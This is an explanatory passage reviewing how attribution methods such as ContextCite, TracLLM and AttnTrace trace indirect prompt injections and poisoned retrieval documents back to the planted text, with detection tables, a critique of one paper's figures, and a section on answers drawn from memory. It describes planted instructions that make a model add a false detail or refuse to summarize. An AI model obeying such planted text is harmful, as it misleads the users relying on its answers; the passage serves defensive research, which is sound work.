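A web page or document can contain an instruction meant for the language model instead of the reader. If the model follows it, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection. An instruction that changes the answer should have a high score for that answer, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to rank the sources and marked the top ones for a person to inspect.

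| Model | Type of attack | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | characters found by automated search | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | instruction surrounded by optimized text | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The main text of their paper reports that the planted text ranked first in "more than 95%" of cases for both handwritten and optimized attacks. The table supports this only for Llama-3-8B. Pooling all 133 cases gives about 95%, but mainly because 91 of them come from that one experiment. The Phi-3-mini samples are also small. If 18 of 20 handwritten instructions ranked first, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The paper also has minor errors, since no whole number of cases out of 22 gives 85%, and its table swaps the citations for the two automated attacks.

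Of the automated attacks, these tests included only those that had succeeded to some degree, which is reasonable because a planted instruction that changes nothing has no effect to trace. The search-based attack worked on only about 2% of 1,000 articles, and the Llama attack worked on 91 of 100.

Some of the failures came from instructions that changed the answer only slightly. In one case, the planted text told the model to mention a different variety of pool in an answer about a professional player. The answer still came mostly from the article, with one false detail added, so ordinary sentences ranked above the instruction. Scoring only the false detail should help and needs no new removals, but someone first has to suspect that detail.

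Another apparent failure may have been a correct attribution. The planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's death. The model refused to summarize that article even without the planted text.

Planted instructions are harder to find when the context contains several copies. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same instruction five times in documents that averaged 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. They split each document into 100-word passages and had each method select five. In a second test, they added five false documents per question to a search system's database. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with more methods. The table shows the share of selected passages that were planted, as a range over three datasets,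 and the computing time on one of the datasets with planted instructions.

| Method | Planted instructions | False documents | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 411 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 404 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 | 3 |
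| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 22 |

With five copies, leave-one-out fails because removing one leaves four. Random removals do better, but the signal is weaker than with two copies. If any one copy is enough to add 4 to the logit, each copy has a coefficient of 0.25 when there are five, compared with 2 when there are two.

Testing each passage on its own works well here because every copy is sufficient. It works poorly when two planted texts have an effect only together, like sources E and F. With GPT-4o-mini and such a pair of instructions, this method found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM, which also tests passages in groups, found 95%.

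AttnTrace uses attention weights. Five copies split the model's attention, so the method draws 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. A subset usually contains fewer copies, so each receives more attention.

These tests all start from an answer already known to be wrong. Every answer has a highest-scoring source, and for an answer that no attack has influenced, that source is usually the evidence, so a high score alone can't reveal an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore used AttnTrace to select the most influential passages and then ran separate injection detectors on those, which made the detectors more accurate on long contexts.

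### When the model already knew the answer

In all three uses, a source can support the answer and still score near zero because the model knew the fact from training. Suppose a model has learned that the bridge opened in 1932, so that

g = 2 − 1.5·C.

With all four sources present, the probability of "1932" is 0.62, the same as in the original example. But A and B now have coefficients of 0, like D.

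When the scores are used to check the answer, any of A, B and D could rank first by chance. In a context with a hundred sources, the top few would probably all be irrelevant, and the model could reject a correct answer because they don't support it. Shortening the context could remove A and B, the only passages a reader could use to confirm the date. When the scores are used to find planted text, a false document that repeats a mistake the model already makes would score near zero, although it could mislead another model.

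Running the model once more with no context can reveal when low scores are uninformative. Here the probability of "1932" rises to 0.88 without the sources, whereas in the original example it falls to 0.12. When the answer is about as probable without the context as with it, or more so, low scores don't show whether the sources support it, and someone has to read the sources to check.

Bouke blames this problem for the poor results on RAGBench, where a model can often answer the questions from memory. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because RAGBench also had the longest contexts, and the experiment cut off the end of about a quarter of them.

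If an answer has a high probability without the context, the model could have produced it from memory, but may not have. Brink and colleagues studied which source models use by training a classifier on the models' internal states. Each training answer could have come from only one source, because either the passage contained a name that the model couldn't produce from memory, or they had removed a name that it could. They then gave models questions that could be answered from either source. The classifier attributed 87.1% of those answers to the context. When the passage was irrelevant, it attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present.

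The 87.1% still depends on the classifier being right, since nobody can observe the true origin of such an answer. The classifier was also less reliable when an unrelated passage contained the answer, scoring 0.724 compared with more than 0.9 in the ordinary tests. But the 87.1% result agrees with Abbas and colleagues' experiments with edited passages.

Removal scores and the classifier can therefore disagree about the same answer without either being wrong. The model may take the date from A, yet removing A doesn't change the answer because the model has also memorized the date, and the experimenter can't delete that memory. In this case, changing the date in both A and B, as Abbas and colleagues did with real passages, is a better test.

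The increase in errors also depends on which wrong origin the model relies on. Brink and colleagues found that errors rose by up to 70% when a model used an irrelevant passage instead of memory, but by only about 30% when it used memory instead of a relevant passage.
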